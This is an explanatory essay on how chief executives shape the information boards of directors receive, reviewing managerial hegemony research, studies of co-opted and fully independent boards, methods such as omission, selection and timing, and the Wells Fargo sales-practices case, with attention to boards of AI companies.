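# Chief executive control over the information boards use to oversee them

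## What boards do and how they come to know things

A board of directors holds final legal authority over a company's management. Shareholders elect the directors of an ordinary business, while in many non-profit organisations the sitting directors choose new ones. The board appoints the chief executive officer (from here on "the chief"), sets the chief's pay and can dismiss them. The chief runs the company with a staff that may number in the tens of thousands, while most boards meet about every other month. The directors therefore supervise someone who knows far more about the company than they do, and they learn most of what they know about it from the chief or people who report to the chief. Some scholars argue that managers control boards in practice, despite boards' legal authority, a theory known as managerial hegemony.

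### Two tasks

Boards supervise the company by checking how it and its chief executive are doing, and they replace the chief executive if necessary. They also advise the chief executive on large decisions, such as whether to buy a rival or leave a market. *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026), a guide from the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland and the firm Board Intelligence, makes much the same distinction between a board's "supervising" and "steering" roles.

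Boards' reliance on the chief executive for information does less harm to their advice than to their supervision. A chief who wants advice on a takeover has good reason to describe it fairly, since a slanted description would get slanted advice, though many chiefs want approval more than advice. When directors judge the chief's performance, the chief is their main source of information and has a stake in their conclusion.

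Directors differ in how close they are to the chief executive. An inside director is also an executive of the company, and at large American companies the chief executive is often the only one. An independent director is not an employee and has no material tie to the company or its chief executive. A retired executive or a founder's relative may be neither. Independence in this sense concerns money and loyalty, so a director can be fully independent and still know almost nothing that management has not supplied. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Boards Can Be Better*, an article from the time of the subprime mortgage crisis, observed that "nominally independent" directors often get the facts they need to judge management from management itself.

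Boards do much of their detailed work in committees. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) reports that American companies in the Russell 3000 share index had an average of 10.3 directors, and that the median size of each main committee was four. The audit committee oversees the accounts and deals with the outside auditor, the compensation committee handles executives' pay, and the nominating and governance committee looks for new directors. American stock-exchange rules generally reserve these seats for independent directors, so at most listed companies the chief executive sits on none of these committees.

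### One meeting, from agenda to minutes

Large listed companies plan board meetings long in advance. *Directors Want Less Volume, More Insight* (Morrison, 2026) summarises an American report in which nearly two-thirds of organisations set their regular board dates at least two years ahead. The corporate secretary, who handles the board's business, or the general counsel, the company's senior lawyer, usually writes the first draft of the agenda later. At some companies one person does both jobs. One secretary told the researchers, "Nothing gets on the agenda unless I, as the corporate secretary, put it there."

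The secretary is an employee, though, and does not decide alone. In ACC Docket's *The Practitioner's Guide to Building Efficient Board and Committee Processes*, a veteran company lawyer describing how the work gets done tells the drafter to include whatever topics the chief feels a need to raise. The draft then goes for approval to the chair, the chief, the committee chairs and the lead director, an independent director chosen to lead the others, typically where the chair is not independent. In *The Biggest Problem With Board Meeting Agendas*, written for the law firm Cooley, Romanek wants the chair or lead director to do a dry run of all the materials before the other directors get them, and the chief to be "heavily involved" in setting the agenda.

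The value of those approvals depends a good deal on who chairs the board. *CEO/Chair Leadership Structures* (Morrison, 2026) reported that the chief also chaired the board at 42% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, in 2025, down from 47% in 2020. The recruitment firm Spencer Stuart counted independent chairs at another 42%. At the remaining companies, roughly one in six, the chair is neither the chief nor independent, and is often a former chief or a founder. Where the chief is also the chair, the lead director and the committee chairs are the only people approving the agenda who do not work for the company. Whether or not the chief is the chair, a chief can usually get an item onto the agenda and would struggle to keep off one that a director insisted on, but directors can insist only on matters they have heard about.

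The board pack is the set of papers that management sends directors before a meeting. The chief has more control here than at any other step, because the people who write the pack work for the chief. Each paper normally has an executive sponsor, a senior manager who answers for its content. The secretary gathers the papers but may not have the authority to send a bad one back. One participant in the roundtables behind the Pantelides guide said that their team did not review papers, and that the sponsors, who were supposed to, generally had no time. Company lawyers read the drafts for a different purpose. The ACC Docket guide advises them to catch phrases such as "market share" that could hurt the company in a later lawsuit or investigation. It also says a covering letter from the chief is useful for putting the topics in context. Pantelides reports that managers get a clear, detailed brief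 on what the board needs at only 56% of organisations.

The pack is also long. The same guide puts the average at 220 pages in 2025, up 27% since 2019, and estimates that reading it would take seven to twenty hours. Directors spend about four, though that figure is anecdotal. The exact numbers warrant some caution because Board Intelligence sells help with board papers and so benefits if the problem looks large. It also co-produced the American report, in which half of organisations had heard from directors that the materials were too long. Still, even a pack half as long would take more than four hours to read at all but the fastest of the estimated reading speeds. Directors who cannot read everything rely on the executive summaries, which management also writes.

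Before the meeting, executives also brief directors in person. The ACC Docket guide suggests giving each committee chair a "liaison" from management, such as the chief financial officer for the audit committee or the head of human resources for the compensation committee. On complicated questions, often about incentive pay, it suggests that management meet every member of the committee beforehand. This is sensible, since few directors can absorb a bonus formula without preparation. But a director may then have heard management's case, with no colleague present to object, before the committee first discusses it. The chief executive can influence these conversations without attending them, because subordinates conduct them.

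At the meeting, executives present their own papers. Directors surveyed by Spencer Stuart (2024) complained that management presentations take up huge portions of the time. The chair runs the session, often from an annotated agenda prepared by the secretary. Any director may ask anything, but the chief executive usually decides which managers are in the room to answer, and those managers answer in front of their boss.

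The chief has least control over the executive session, a part of the meeting that the independent directors hold by themselves. (Boards also use this name for a private talk between the directors and the chief.) Audit committees also hold private sessions with the heads of the control functions, the teams whose job is to check the rest of the company: internal audit, compliance, legal and risk, and at AI companies the safety teams. The ACC Docket guide describes a committee that sees each of these people separately at every meeting. In the ordinary cycle, such sessions come closest to an independent channel, meaning a source of information that the chief cannot select, edit or punish anyone for using. They fall short because the chief usually has a say in the pay and careers of the people who run the control functions, and could use it to punish them.

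These sessions have practical limits too. In the 2024 survey, 81% of directors said they had enough time for them, but one wrote that the "real meaty issues" always seemed to come up there, in "a minor slot on the agenda". The ACC Docket guide favors holding the independent directors' session before the main meeting, so that there is time to change any decision management thinks unworkable. It adds that under most companies' bylaws the board cannot pass a resolution unless every director has been invited, so the chief executive, who is normally a director, may have to come back in for the vote.

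After the meeting, the secretary writes the minutes, typically within two weeks according to *Director Essentials*, from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), an American membership body. The ACC Docket guide advises the secretary to send each presenter the passage about their own item for comment, after which the general counsel reviews the whole draft. Management therefore drafts the record and the directors approve it, but lawyers want it to contain little detail. The guide advises noting that the board asked questions and that "management responded", without recording the response. It also tells directors not to keep their own copies of the papers. Both practices are meant to limit what a hostile litigant could obtain. As a result, a director who later wants to check what the chief executive told the board about a risk may find only a line saying that a discussion took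 place.

Between meetings, the usual update is a letter from the chief.

All of this applies to large companies with staff to do this work. In a small private company, NACD notes, an owner who is also the chief executive may set the board's calendar with the help of a few trusted advisers.

### Directors' time and information asymmetry

Being a director is a part-time job. Sikora, who works for NACD, reports that independent directors now give the role more than 300 hours a year, up from under 250 a decade ago. The 2024 survey found 242 hours for directors of public companies, counting travel, and an earlier Spencer Stuart survey found 321, though that average rests on a follow-up with only 95 directors. All of these figures are self-reported. If 300 is roughly right, a director spends about seven and a half working weeks a year on a company whose chief executive works there full time. Directors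 told EY (2026) that the load is still growing, partly because they have to understand what AI is doing to the business. It cannot grow indefinitely, partly because, as Sikora points out, a director who spends too much time at the company invites doubts about their independence from it.

Information asymmetry is the gap between what management knows and what the board knows, and some gap is unavoidable. According to the MIT Sloan Management Review article, directors cannot assess the company accurately if management picks the information to suit itself or hands over masses of raw data. The article recommends that the board and management agree on a short list of measures, ideally the ones management uses itself. The finance chief of the retailer Staples told the magazine that his board's monthly update carried the same indicators managers used to review their own business units, a practice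 he admitted was unusual. The article also cites a survey, now nearly two decades old, in which more than two-thirds of directors had no independent source of information.

Ninety per cent of directors rely on paid coaches or informal advisers for perspective on company matters, according to the study *Director Kitchen Cabinets*. An outside adviser can explain what a board paper means or what a competitor would do, but cannot tell the director what the paper left out unless the adviser has contacts inside the company.

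### Poor chiefs and dangerous chiefs

Most writing on boards is about chiefs who run the company badly, and shared measures work for that problem. A poor chief can hide trouble, sometimes for years, but sales fall, cash runs short, customers leave, and the evidence eventually reaches people the chief does not employ, such as the outside auditor, lenders and investors. The board may act late, and the delay costs money, but it usually still has the power to act.

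A dangerous chief executive here means one who would use the company or its technology to seize power or override its safety limits, and who hides this from the board. Such a person may be an excellent manager. Revenue may be rising, the auditor may be satisfied, and every agreed measure may look good, because none of them measures the chief executive's intentions. An intention to misuse power may do no harm until the chief executive acts on it, and the board may be unable to dismiss a chief executive who has already seized power. Directors can wait for results before judging a poor manager, but they would have to judge a dangerous one beforehand, from evidence of intent that the person is trying to hide.

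Someone planning to get around a safety limit will probably have to give instructions, ask for access, move staff or pressure whoever enforces the limit. Each of these actions leaves traces in company records or employees' memories. Little of this evidence would appear in the accounts, and a chief executive would have no reason to include it in the board pack.

Boards have an especially hard job at the few companies that build the most capable AI systems. These systems are consequential enough that one person's control over them would matter well beyond the shareholders. Few outsiders can judge them. An oil company's directors can hire an independent engineer to check its reserves, but many of the people able to assess an unreleased AI system work for the company that built it or for a competitor. Much of the work is also secret, for commercial reasons and for security reasons that are often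 good, so a director cannot simply ask a knowledgeable friend what a worrying result means. A chief executive could cite the same reasons to withhold information from the board.

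## Managerial hegemony and the evidence on chief executive power

The theory of managerial hegemony holds that boards normally depend on their chief executives, at ordinary companies as much as at secretive ones. It makes three factual claims: chiefs choose the directors, who therefore owe something to the person they have to judge; chiefs set the board's agenda; and chiefs supply the facts for its discussions. If all three are true, directors will approve almost anything that reaches them, and their legal power to dismiss the chief will matter only in a crisis too obvious to hide. But any one of the claims could be false while the others are true. For example, a board that the chief had no hand in choosing might still know only what the chief reports.

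### Where the theory came from

The starting point is *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), in which the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means sorted the 200 largest American companies outside finance by who controlled them. They concluded that managers controlled 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth, because no shareholder owned enough to outvote them. They judged control by the power to select directors. Shareholders who missed the annual meeting could sign a proxy, a form that lets someone else vote for them, and managers ran the collection of proxies. Klein (1998), in *Affiliated Directors*, objects that Berle and Means asserted this last point without evidence, and that they wrote before the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 regulated proxy voting.

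Berle and Means wrote mostly about shareholders, while Myles Mace, a Harvard Business School professor, studied the boards themselves. For *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971), he interviewed executives and directors at length about what directors did and compared their answers with what law and textbooks expected. He found that most boards did not set strategy, ask searching questions or choose the next chief executive. The chief executive picked the directors, and everyone understood that they were there to give advice when asked. But chief executives prepared plans more carefully when they had to explain them to outsiders, and directors stepped in when the chief executive died or the company was plainly failing. In a 1986 passage that Klein quotes, Mace wrote that chief executives "still control board membership".

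*Pawns or Potentates* (1989), by Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver, combined a questionnaire for outside directors with interviews and case studies of boards in trouble. Outsiders were by then a majority on most large American boards, and took the job more seriously than the directors Mace had studied. Lorsch and MacIver still thought the chief usually had more power, because the chief knew more, controlled the agenda and benefited from an unwritten rule against criticising the chief in front of others. According to Malenko, an economist who studies conformity on boards, 49% of the directors they surveyed felt inhibited about taking a minority position, and one of the main reasons was fear of looking incompetent or uninformed to their peers. Limited information can cause that fear, because a director who has seen only the board pack cannot be sure that an objection isn't based on a misunderstanding.

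Both books rely on what directors said about themselves. Directors have good reason to exaggerate their vigilance, so their admissions of passivity are fairly believable. Interviews are much weaker evidence of how common passivity is or how much harm it does.

### Four sources of power

Chief executives also differ in how much power they have. Finkelstein (1992), in *Power in Top Management Teams*, distinguished four sources of power among senior executives. Structural power comes from formal position, including titles and much higher pay than colleagues. Ownership power comes from holding shares, or from being the founder or a founder's relative. Expert power comes from the ability to handle problems critical to the company. Prestige power comes from status outside the company, such as seats on other boards or an elite education, which leads people to assume that the executive is able and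 well connected.

Only structural power appears on an organisation chart, and it is also the easiest kind for a board to reduce, for instance by appointing someone else as chair. Doing so does not reduce the chief executive's other sources of power. A founder with a majority of the votes can still replace the directors. A chief executive whom the directors regard as the only person who understands the product can dismiss an objection as technically naive, and directors with no way to check have little to say in reply. Expert power probably matters more at a company building advanced AI than at a retailer.

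### The economists' reply

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, gave a more favourable account of boards. They divided any large decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out and checking the result. A sensible organisation gives proposing and carrying out to managers, and approving and checking to people who are not managers. On this view, a board that ratifies the chief executive's proposals is doing its job. Outside directors have a reason to do that job honestly because many of them run other organisations and want a reputation for good judgment.

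Agency theory studies how owners can control the managers who act for them. Dallas (1988), in *Two Models of Corporate Governance*, summarises its conclusion that shareholders would bargain for closer board supervision if it were worth the cost, and that companies with worse arrangements would lose out to their competitors. Dallas disagrees, arguing that managers use their strategic position inside the company to weaken everyone else's influence, so the arrangements that survive may be the ones that suit managers.

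Agency theory and managerial hegemony theory both predict that boards will approve nearly everything, so approval counts do little to distinguish them. They differ on what happens when a proposal or a chief executive is bad. Agency theorists expect directors to reject the proposal or dismiss the chief executive, or expect the chief executive to anticipate this and behave well, while hegemony theorists expect the proposal to pass and the chief executive to stay. Evidence from occasions when directors had good reason to act is therefore more useful.

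Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, offered a third account, in which a board's independence results from bargaining between the directors and the chief executive. In their model, directors dislike monitoring, some more than others. They are unsure at first how able the chief executive is, and learn from results. A chief executive who does well becomes hard to replace, gains leverage over pay and board appointments, and uses some of this leverage to get directors who monitor less closely. One who does badly has no leverage, and either loses the job or faces new directors who are more independent.

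If successful chief executives earn friendly boards, a friendly board may be a sign of a good chief, and its reluctance to fire that chief after one bad year may be reasonable. This makes research on boards harder to interpret. The arrangement is also bad for catching a dangerous chief, because oversight becomes weakest after a run of success, regardless of what the chief intends to do with the company.

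### Who picks the directors

Until the early 2000s, many chief executives openly took part in choosing directors by sitting on the nominating committee. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, studied 766 outside directors whom Fortune 500 companies appointed in the mid-1990s. Where the chief executive sat on the nominating committee, or the company had no such committee, boards appointed fewer independent directors and more "gray" ones, meaning outsiders with a conflict of interest. The share price also responded less favourably to a new independent director when the chief executive had been involved in the choice, perhaps because investors doubted the director's independence. These findings are correlations, and companies that let the chief executive nominate directors probably differed from the others in other ways too.

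Klein tested hegemony directly, on about 450 companies in the S&P 500 index in each of 1992 and 1993. She measured a chief's control by how long the chief had been on the board and whether the chief sat on the nominating committee or the company had none. Chiefs with more control had more inside directors and fewer outsiders on their boards, which fits the theory. But control was unrelated to the share of affiliated directors, who made up 19% of these boards. Affiliated directors are former employees, relatives of the chief and people who do significant business with the company, so a domineering chief might be expected to favour them. Klein concluded that companies mostly appoint them for their expertise or connections. Relatives were the exception, and were most common where the chief had a large say in nominations. She also found little systematic link between the types of directors on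 a board and the company's performance.

This is evidence against the strongest form of the theory, but it has two limits. First, as Klein says, comparing companies would show nothing if every chief executive dominated to the same degree. Second, a chief executive looking for loyal directors has no need to pick affiliated ones, because an old friend who has never sold the company anything counts as independent.

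In 2002 the American stock exchanges changed their rules to require a majority of independent directors on each board and to reduce the chief executive's direct role in nominations, but the chief's informal influence survived. *Searching For Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2023) uses data from a rule that requires companies to disclose who recommended each new independent director. Among 5,330 new directors for whom companies did so, 44% came from search firms, about 30% from existing independent directors, 15% from the chief and 5% from other executives. The categories overlap slightly, and shareholders account for most of the rest. About a quarter of the directors whom search firms recommended already had a direct connection to someone on the board, and in 70% of those cases that person was the chief.

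The directors whom chiefs recommended did behave somewhat differently. Shareholders cast more votes against them than against directors whom independent colleagues had recommended, which Ferri and colleagues read as a sign that they sided with management. The same people had not attracted unusual opposition on other boards earlier, so Ferri and colleagues think being recommended by the chief changed how they acted, consciously or not. It seems at least as likely that chiefs may know who is personally loyal to them and recommend those people, whose loyalty would not show on someone else's board.

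Much of the data is also missing, because companies ignored the disclosure rule for 74% of new directors. Ferri and colleagues found some signs that companies were especially reluctant to disclose that the chief executive had recommended a director. The researchers make no causal claim.

### Directors who arrive after the chief

Legal independence may be the wrong thing to measure. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) proposed measuring the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. They call these directors "co-opted", reasoning that a chief executive has some influence over every appointment made during their tenure, if only by approving the candidates, whom shareholders almost always elect. In their data on the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies, from 1996 to 2010, an average of 69% of directors were independent,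 but 47% had joined after the chief executive took office. Only about a third of the average board was both independent and appointed before then.

They then asked whether boards dismissed chiefs after poor share returns. On their index of how strongly poor returns raise the chance of a forced exit, a board with the average share of co-opted directors scored 1.33. A board one standard deviation above that, at about 79% co-opted, scored 0.48, and a wholly co-opted board scored 0.09, which is close to no response. The share of independent directors made no detectable difference. Chiefs with more co-opted boards also earned more, though their pay was no more closely tied to results, and they spent more on buildings and equipment. The directors who did respond to poor results were the independent ones who had joined the board before the chief took office, even though many of them had hired the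 chief and might have been expected to defend their choice.

Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so Coles and colleagues counted every departure before the age of 60 as forced, which must include some people who left for better jobs. Their method also drops every company that never had such a departure, leaving 2,152 of more than 18,000 observations. In the same regressions, co-option by itself is associated with a higher chance of a forced exit. That may be an artefact, because the method compares each company with itself over time, and a chief leaves at the end of their tenure, when most of the board has joined since they took over. Still, the result complicates the simple story of a captured board protecting its chief.

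Hermalin and Weisbach's bargain poses a deeper problem, since successful chiefs may earn both co-opted boards and more patience from directors. Coles and colleagues addressed this with the 2002 rule change, which required companies without an independent majority to add independent directors. These directors were new and therefore co-opted by definition, so the rule raised co-option at companies that had not chosen it. The results there were largely the same, which is the best causal evidence that co-option weakens supervision. The reform was intended to strengthen boards, but it also added directors to some of them who had arrived under the sitting chief.

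Later work extends the pattern to other checks on the chief, though the links it reports are associations. *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) links co-opted directors to company rules that make a hostile takeover harder, and notes that the number of such directors has risen since 2002. A takeover is one of the few ways to remove a chief whom the board will not dismiss. *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* reports that co-opted boards are less likely to adopt clawbacks, which let a company recover pay it has already awarded. The difference is larger where a co-opted director sits on the compensation committee, and where the company is more likely to need the provision.

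*The bright side of co-opted boards* presents evidence that these boards promote innovation, because a chief who is less afraid of dismissal can back projects that may fail. That is plausible, and a company might reasonably want its chief to take such risks, but the same protection would shelter a chief who overruled a safety objection. *Co-opted directors and powerful CEOs* reports that chiefs with more co-opted boards have less power, as measured by their share of top executives' pay. The proposed explanation is that a chief with a lenient board needs less formal power. If so, a board that checks only for Finkelstein's structural power could find little of it in a chief who faces hardly any supervision.

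### Approval and silence

Researchers rarely get access to records of board meetings. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) draws on detailed minutes from 11 Israeli companies in which the state held a substantial stake. About two-thirds of the issues the directors discussed were supervisory. Management presented a single option on 99% of issues, and the boards disagreed with the chief executive on 2.5%. But directors asked for more information on 8% of issues and took some initiative on another 8%. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or declined to vote with the chief executive.

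These boards were clearly paying attention, but directors who are given one option can only accept, reject or delay it, and they seldom know enough to propose an alternative. Because the state was a large owner, the chiefs probably had less influence over who sat on these boards than American chiefs do. This suggests that a chief can control the choices put to a board without having picked its members. The study describes 11 unusual companies and does not test causation. The 2.5% figure fits both theories, for the reason given above.

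Directors can also stay quiet for reasons unrelated to loyalty. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, studied a mistake that groups often make, in which each member has private doubts but takes the others' silence as a sign that they have none. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, they surveyed outside directors at more than 200 midsized public companies. When a company was doing badly, its outside directors tended to underestimate how many colleagues shared their concerns about its strategy. They kept their doubts to themselves, and the company kept its strategy. Because the study relied on a survey, its results are consistent with this explanation but cannot rule out others.

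This result is hard to explain with hegemony theory, since these directors did not need to be loyal to the chief executive to fail at their job. Their failure is still convenient for a chief executive with something to hide. The directors might share enough concern to act but never discover that they share it. An executive session gives them a chance to discuss their concerns, provided someone is willing to speak first.

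### Independence is not knowledge

Researchers have struggled for decades to show that independent directors improve companies. Coles and colleagues say this is because many of those directors are co-opted. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) argue instead, in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, that outsiders help only where they can find out what is going on. They too used the rule changes of the early 2000s. They estimated how hard each company was for outsiders to understand, using public signs such as how many stock analysts followed it and how far the analysts' forecasts disagreed. Performance improved as outsiders joined companies where information was easy to get, and got worse where it was hard to get. These effects roughly cancel out in studies that pool all companies, which is why those studies find so little.

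Both explanations could be true. Duchin and colleagues' finding is more worrying for AI companies because few outsiders can judge those companies' work.

Independent directors, however, evidently learn things about their companies that the market does not know. *What Do Independent Directors Know?* (Ravina and Sapienza, 2010) examined directors' trades in their own companies' shares. Independent directors made substantial profits on their purchases, nearly as large as those of executives, and they also sold profitably ahead of bad news. The executives' advantage was larger at companies with the weakest governance, where boards most need to know what executives know. The study measures knowledge and does not test a cause, and the knowledge it detects is the sort that moves share prices. A plan to get around a safety limit might barely affect the share price, or might raise it.

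*Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* (Armstrong, Core and Guay, 2014) examines whether directors can make a company more open. It also treats the 2002 rules as an outside shock, and uses measures such as management forecasts, analysts' forecasts and audited accounts. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Armstrong and Guay said that the influence ran both ways. New independent directors pushed companies towards better information, but adding many of them to an opaque company could leave them making decisions without the information they needed. Guay said that when managers are doing something wrong, "managers are not going to give you that information", and the board then depends on others who examine the company, such as auditors, lenders and regulators.

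Few researchers have asked boards how they gather information. Rutherford (2002), in *Understanding the Agency Relationship Between Boards of Directors and CEOs*, did so with a survey of board chairs and data from 145 companies. He expected the usual markers of a strong board, such as its composition, to predict how actively it sought information, but most of his hypotheses were not supported. Boards with better information also did not relax their other controls on the chief executive. One dissertation with mostly null results is weak evidence, but it gives some reason not to infer how much a board knows from its composition.

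### When the chief is the only insider

The push for independence has also removed the directors who knew the most about the company. Dallas reports in *The Multiple Roles of Corporate Boards of Directors* that the average American public company had five inside directors in 1973 and two in 1998. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside to Full Board Independence* found that the chief executive was the only inside director at 36% of S&P 500 companies in 1999 and at 75% in 2015. On such a board, the chief executive may be the directors' only source for what the finance chief or the head of research knows, and can distort it deliberately or by accident.

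In *The costs of a (nearly) fully independent board*, Faleye (2015) studied about 2,900 American companies from 1998 to 2011. When the chief executive was the only insider on the board, return on assets, a standard measure of profit, was lower by 0.78 percentage points, about a twelfth of the 9.7% average. To test whether information was the reason, Faleye looked separately at companies whose projects would be hard for outsiders to assess and which had little need for outside advice. The difference was 0.88 points at these companies and 0.47 at the others. Chief executives promoted from within also did worse if they had never sat on the board, but only in their first two years.

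Faleye found that companies that later removed insiders from their boards had been about as profitable as the rest, which is evidence against the possibility that low profits led to the removals. He also matched 144 companies that switched to boards with the chief executive as the only insider with similar companies that never did, and the switchers again did worse. His test using the 2002 rules covers 184 companies that had to reach an independent majority, some of which removed every insider except the chief. The estimated loss is about four times larger than in the main analysis, but it is based on only 337 observations, so the direction is more believable than the size. The rules also did not require companies to remove all their other insiders, and those that did so chose to, which makes this weaker causal evidence than it looks. Faleye says that each of his tests has weaknesses, and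 bases his case on the fact that they all point the same way.

His study and those by Coles and colleagues, Duchin and colleagues, and Armstrong and colleagues all rely on the same reforms. Those reforms changed several things at once: a company that complied usually ended up with more independent directors, more co-opted ones and fewer insiders. The researchers in each case attribute the consequences to the change they set out to study, but they cannot all have isolated it cleanly. The four results are best read as evidence from one natural experiment rather than as four separate confirmations.

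Putting executives back on the board would not by itself give it an independent source of information, because inside directors know what the chief is doing but usually owe the chief their jobs. Insiders might still help in a less formal way. Dallas describes a study pooling earlier research, which linked both insider-dominated and outsider-dominated boards to higher returns on assets. She suggests that a group of executives who sit as equals may be less likely to let a dominant chief come to feel invincible. For supervision, she prefers a separate board of only independent directors, or an ombudsperson whom the independent directors appoint for three years and who has access to all company meetings and information. The chief could not choose the ombudsperson or edit their reports, which would make this source largely independent.

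Chief executives may have seen an advantage in being the only insider on the board. Faleye cites research by Joseph and colleagues on 250 of the largest American companies between 1981 and 2007, which found that companies were more likely to adopt such boards when the change served the chief executive's interests and the chief executive was powerful enough to get it. This kind of board looks as independent as possible to shareholders, but it makes the chief executive the main link between the company and its directors.

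## How a chief executive shapes what directors see

A chief executive who is the only insider on a board can mislead the other directors without telling them anything untrue. *Informational Autonomy in the Boardroom* (Sharpe, 2013) sorts boards' information problems into three groups: accuracy, when the information directors receive is wrong or slanted; access, when they have no other way to get it; and assimilation, when they lack the time or skill to absorb it. The chief executive can exploit all three through at least nine methods, only one of which requires lying.

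### The methods

A false statement is a claim to directors that the speaker knows to be untrue, so honest mistakes and optimistic forecasts that the speaker believes do not count. Directors will notice a false statement only if another source contradicts it. Lying is still the riskiest method for the chief executive, because board papers are kept and anyone who later finds the true figure can prove the lie.

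Omission means leaving out a fact that bears on the directors' work, so that the subject never comes up. Every sentence in the board pack can still be true. Directors usually notice only if one of them has asked for the fact and can compare the request with what arrived. A direct question also forces the chief executive to answer, refuse or lie.

Selection means presenting some facts about a subject and holding back others that support a different conclusion. It is probably more dangerous than leaving the subject out entirely, because a director who has just heard a report on safety incidents thinks the subject is covered and has little reason to ask for more. The signs are small, such as a different measure from one quarter to the next or a threshold that nobody explains.

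Management can frame facts without changing them by choosing what to compare them with. Four incidents may be twice last year's number and half a competitor's, and management can mention either comparison in a board paper. It can also frame a decision by presenting its preferred plan next to two that nobody would choose, or by presenting that plan alone, as managers did on nearly every issue in the Israeli board minutes that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied. Directors who have the underlying figures can make other comparisons themselves, so framing is easier to undo than selection.

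Timing means delivering accurate and complete information too late for directors to use it, for instance after the company has signed the contract or on the night before a vote. Directors always notice the delay because they can see the date, but they cannot see the reason for it. Sharpe writes that boards usually get their information at the last minute anyway, so a deliberate delay looks like an ordinary one.

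A chief executive can use volume to hide a fact, by putting it on page 300 of the board pack, where directors miss it. Unlike omission, this gives the chief executive a defence, because the board was technically told. Directors can also fail to follow up on a fact they know. Sharpe's example is Tyco, a conglomerate whose directors knew in 2001 that it lent money to its executives but did not look into the terms or whether the chief executive, Dennis Kozlowski, had repaid his loans.

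The other methods involve people and records rather than the content of the papers. A chief can control who speaks to directors by choosing which managers present, telling the others to stay away from the board, or sitting in on every conversation. Directors may notice that they always hear from the same few people, or that a manager glances at the chief before answering. A lead director with authority might help, but few lead directors had much when Sharpe wrote. In a survey she cites, 29 large American companies had a lead director, but only eight let that person approve the board's agenda and six let them approve the information sent to the board.

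A chief executive can also influence who advises the board. Whoever hires a consultant usually writes the question, and a consultant asked whether the safety team follows its procedures can honestly say yes even if the procedures are useless. Directors can fairly easily check what the consultant was asked by asking to see the terms of engagement.

A chief executive who controls the minutes affects what directors can prove later. Brief minutes aren't evidence of a bad motive, because company lawyers prefer them anyway. A chief executive may also leave awkward information off the slides and say it aloud instead. A director could catch either practice by comparing the draft minutes with memory, which is the only check available to a director who has kept no papers. Neither practice involves a lie unless the minutes record something that did not happen.

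OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 for not being "consistently candid", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any of these methods. The methods work just as well when an AI system drafts the board papers.

### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, set sales targets that many branch employees could not meet, and some of them opened accounts customers had not asked for. Between January 2011 and March 2016, the bank dismissed about 5,300 people for such practices. Its board says it learned this total only in September 2016, from a settlement with regulators. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) is the independent directors' account of how that happened. Their lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents.

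The directors were also investigating themselves. The four who ran the inquiry included Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the board's Risk Committee, and Stephen Sanger, who had been the lead independent director. The report portrays both fairly favorably. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, complained that it largely leaves out the board's central part in the scandal. According to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote recommended opposing 12 of the bank's 15 directors that month. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail division where the abuses took place, declined, on her lawyers' advice, to be interviewed. So the account is one-sided, though emails from the time support important parts of it.

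The audit committee's materials had mentioned sales "gaming" since at least 2002, in two places. One was a quarterly report mainly about money laundering, which put sales abuses under "False Statement", one of 21 categories of suspicious activity in 2009. The other was an internal audit report of 50 to 150 pages, which grouped them with embezzlement and expense fraud. From 2013 the committee's papers opened with a list of highlights, which never included sales abuses. Management's separate quarterly list of top risks for the whole board typically had 20 to 40 entries, but didn't include sales abuses until 2014.

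This may not have been a deliberate use of volume, although it looks like a textbook example. The audit committee mainly oversees the accounts, and nobody thought the abuses were large enough to affect them. From late 2011, however, Claudia Russ Anderson, the risk officer of Tolstedt's division, challenged how the bank's investigators described the problem to the committee. She told their head that his reporting made it sound "so much worse than it is".

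A Los Angeles Times article about the sales abuses in December 2013 led management to list them for the board as a high risk in February 2014. Hernandez told Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer, to keep his committee informed. The committee wanted Tolstedt to explain in April whether sales targets caused bad behaviour, but she had jury duty and the item came off the agenda. In the following months, managers assured directors that monitoring had improved and the problem was shrinking. Managers lowered the risk rating to medium in February 2015.

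Tolstedt told the committee in April 2015 that 93% of branches scored acceptably on a new measure of sales quality, and that sales complaints to the ethics hotline had fallen by 10%. She evidently did not mention how many people the division was dismissing, because directors first heard of large-scale dismissals a month later. The committee found her presentation superficial and too optimistic, and Hernandez asked for her to come back.

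In early May the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank, and the committee scheduled a session on the matter for 19 May. John Stumpf, who was both chief executive and chair of the board, read a draft of the presentation and told the team to add more, including the number of people dismissed over sales abuses. The next draft gave the number as about 1% of branch employees in each of the previous two years. A lawyer asked what the figure was based on, and someone deleted it during a conference call. Everyone on the call whom the investigators interviewed said they could not remember why. Based on the emails, the investigators thought it was most likely because Russ Anderson had called the figure unreliable and Tolstedt had backed her. The bank's head of internal investigations had defended the figure, and had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014.

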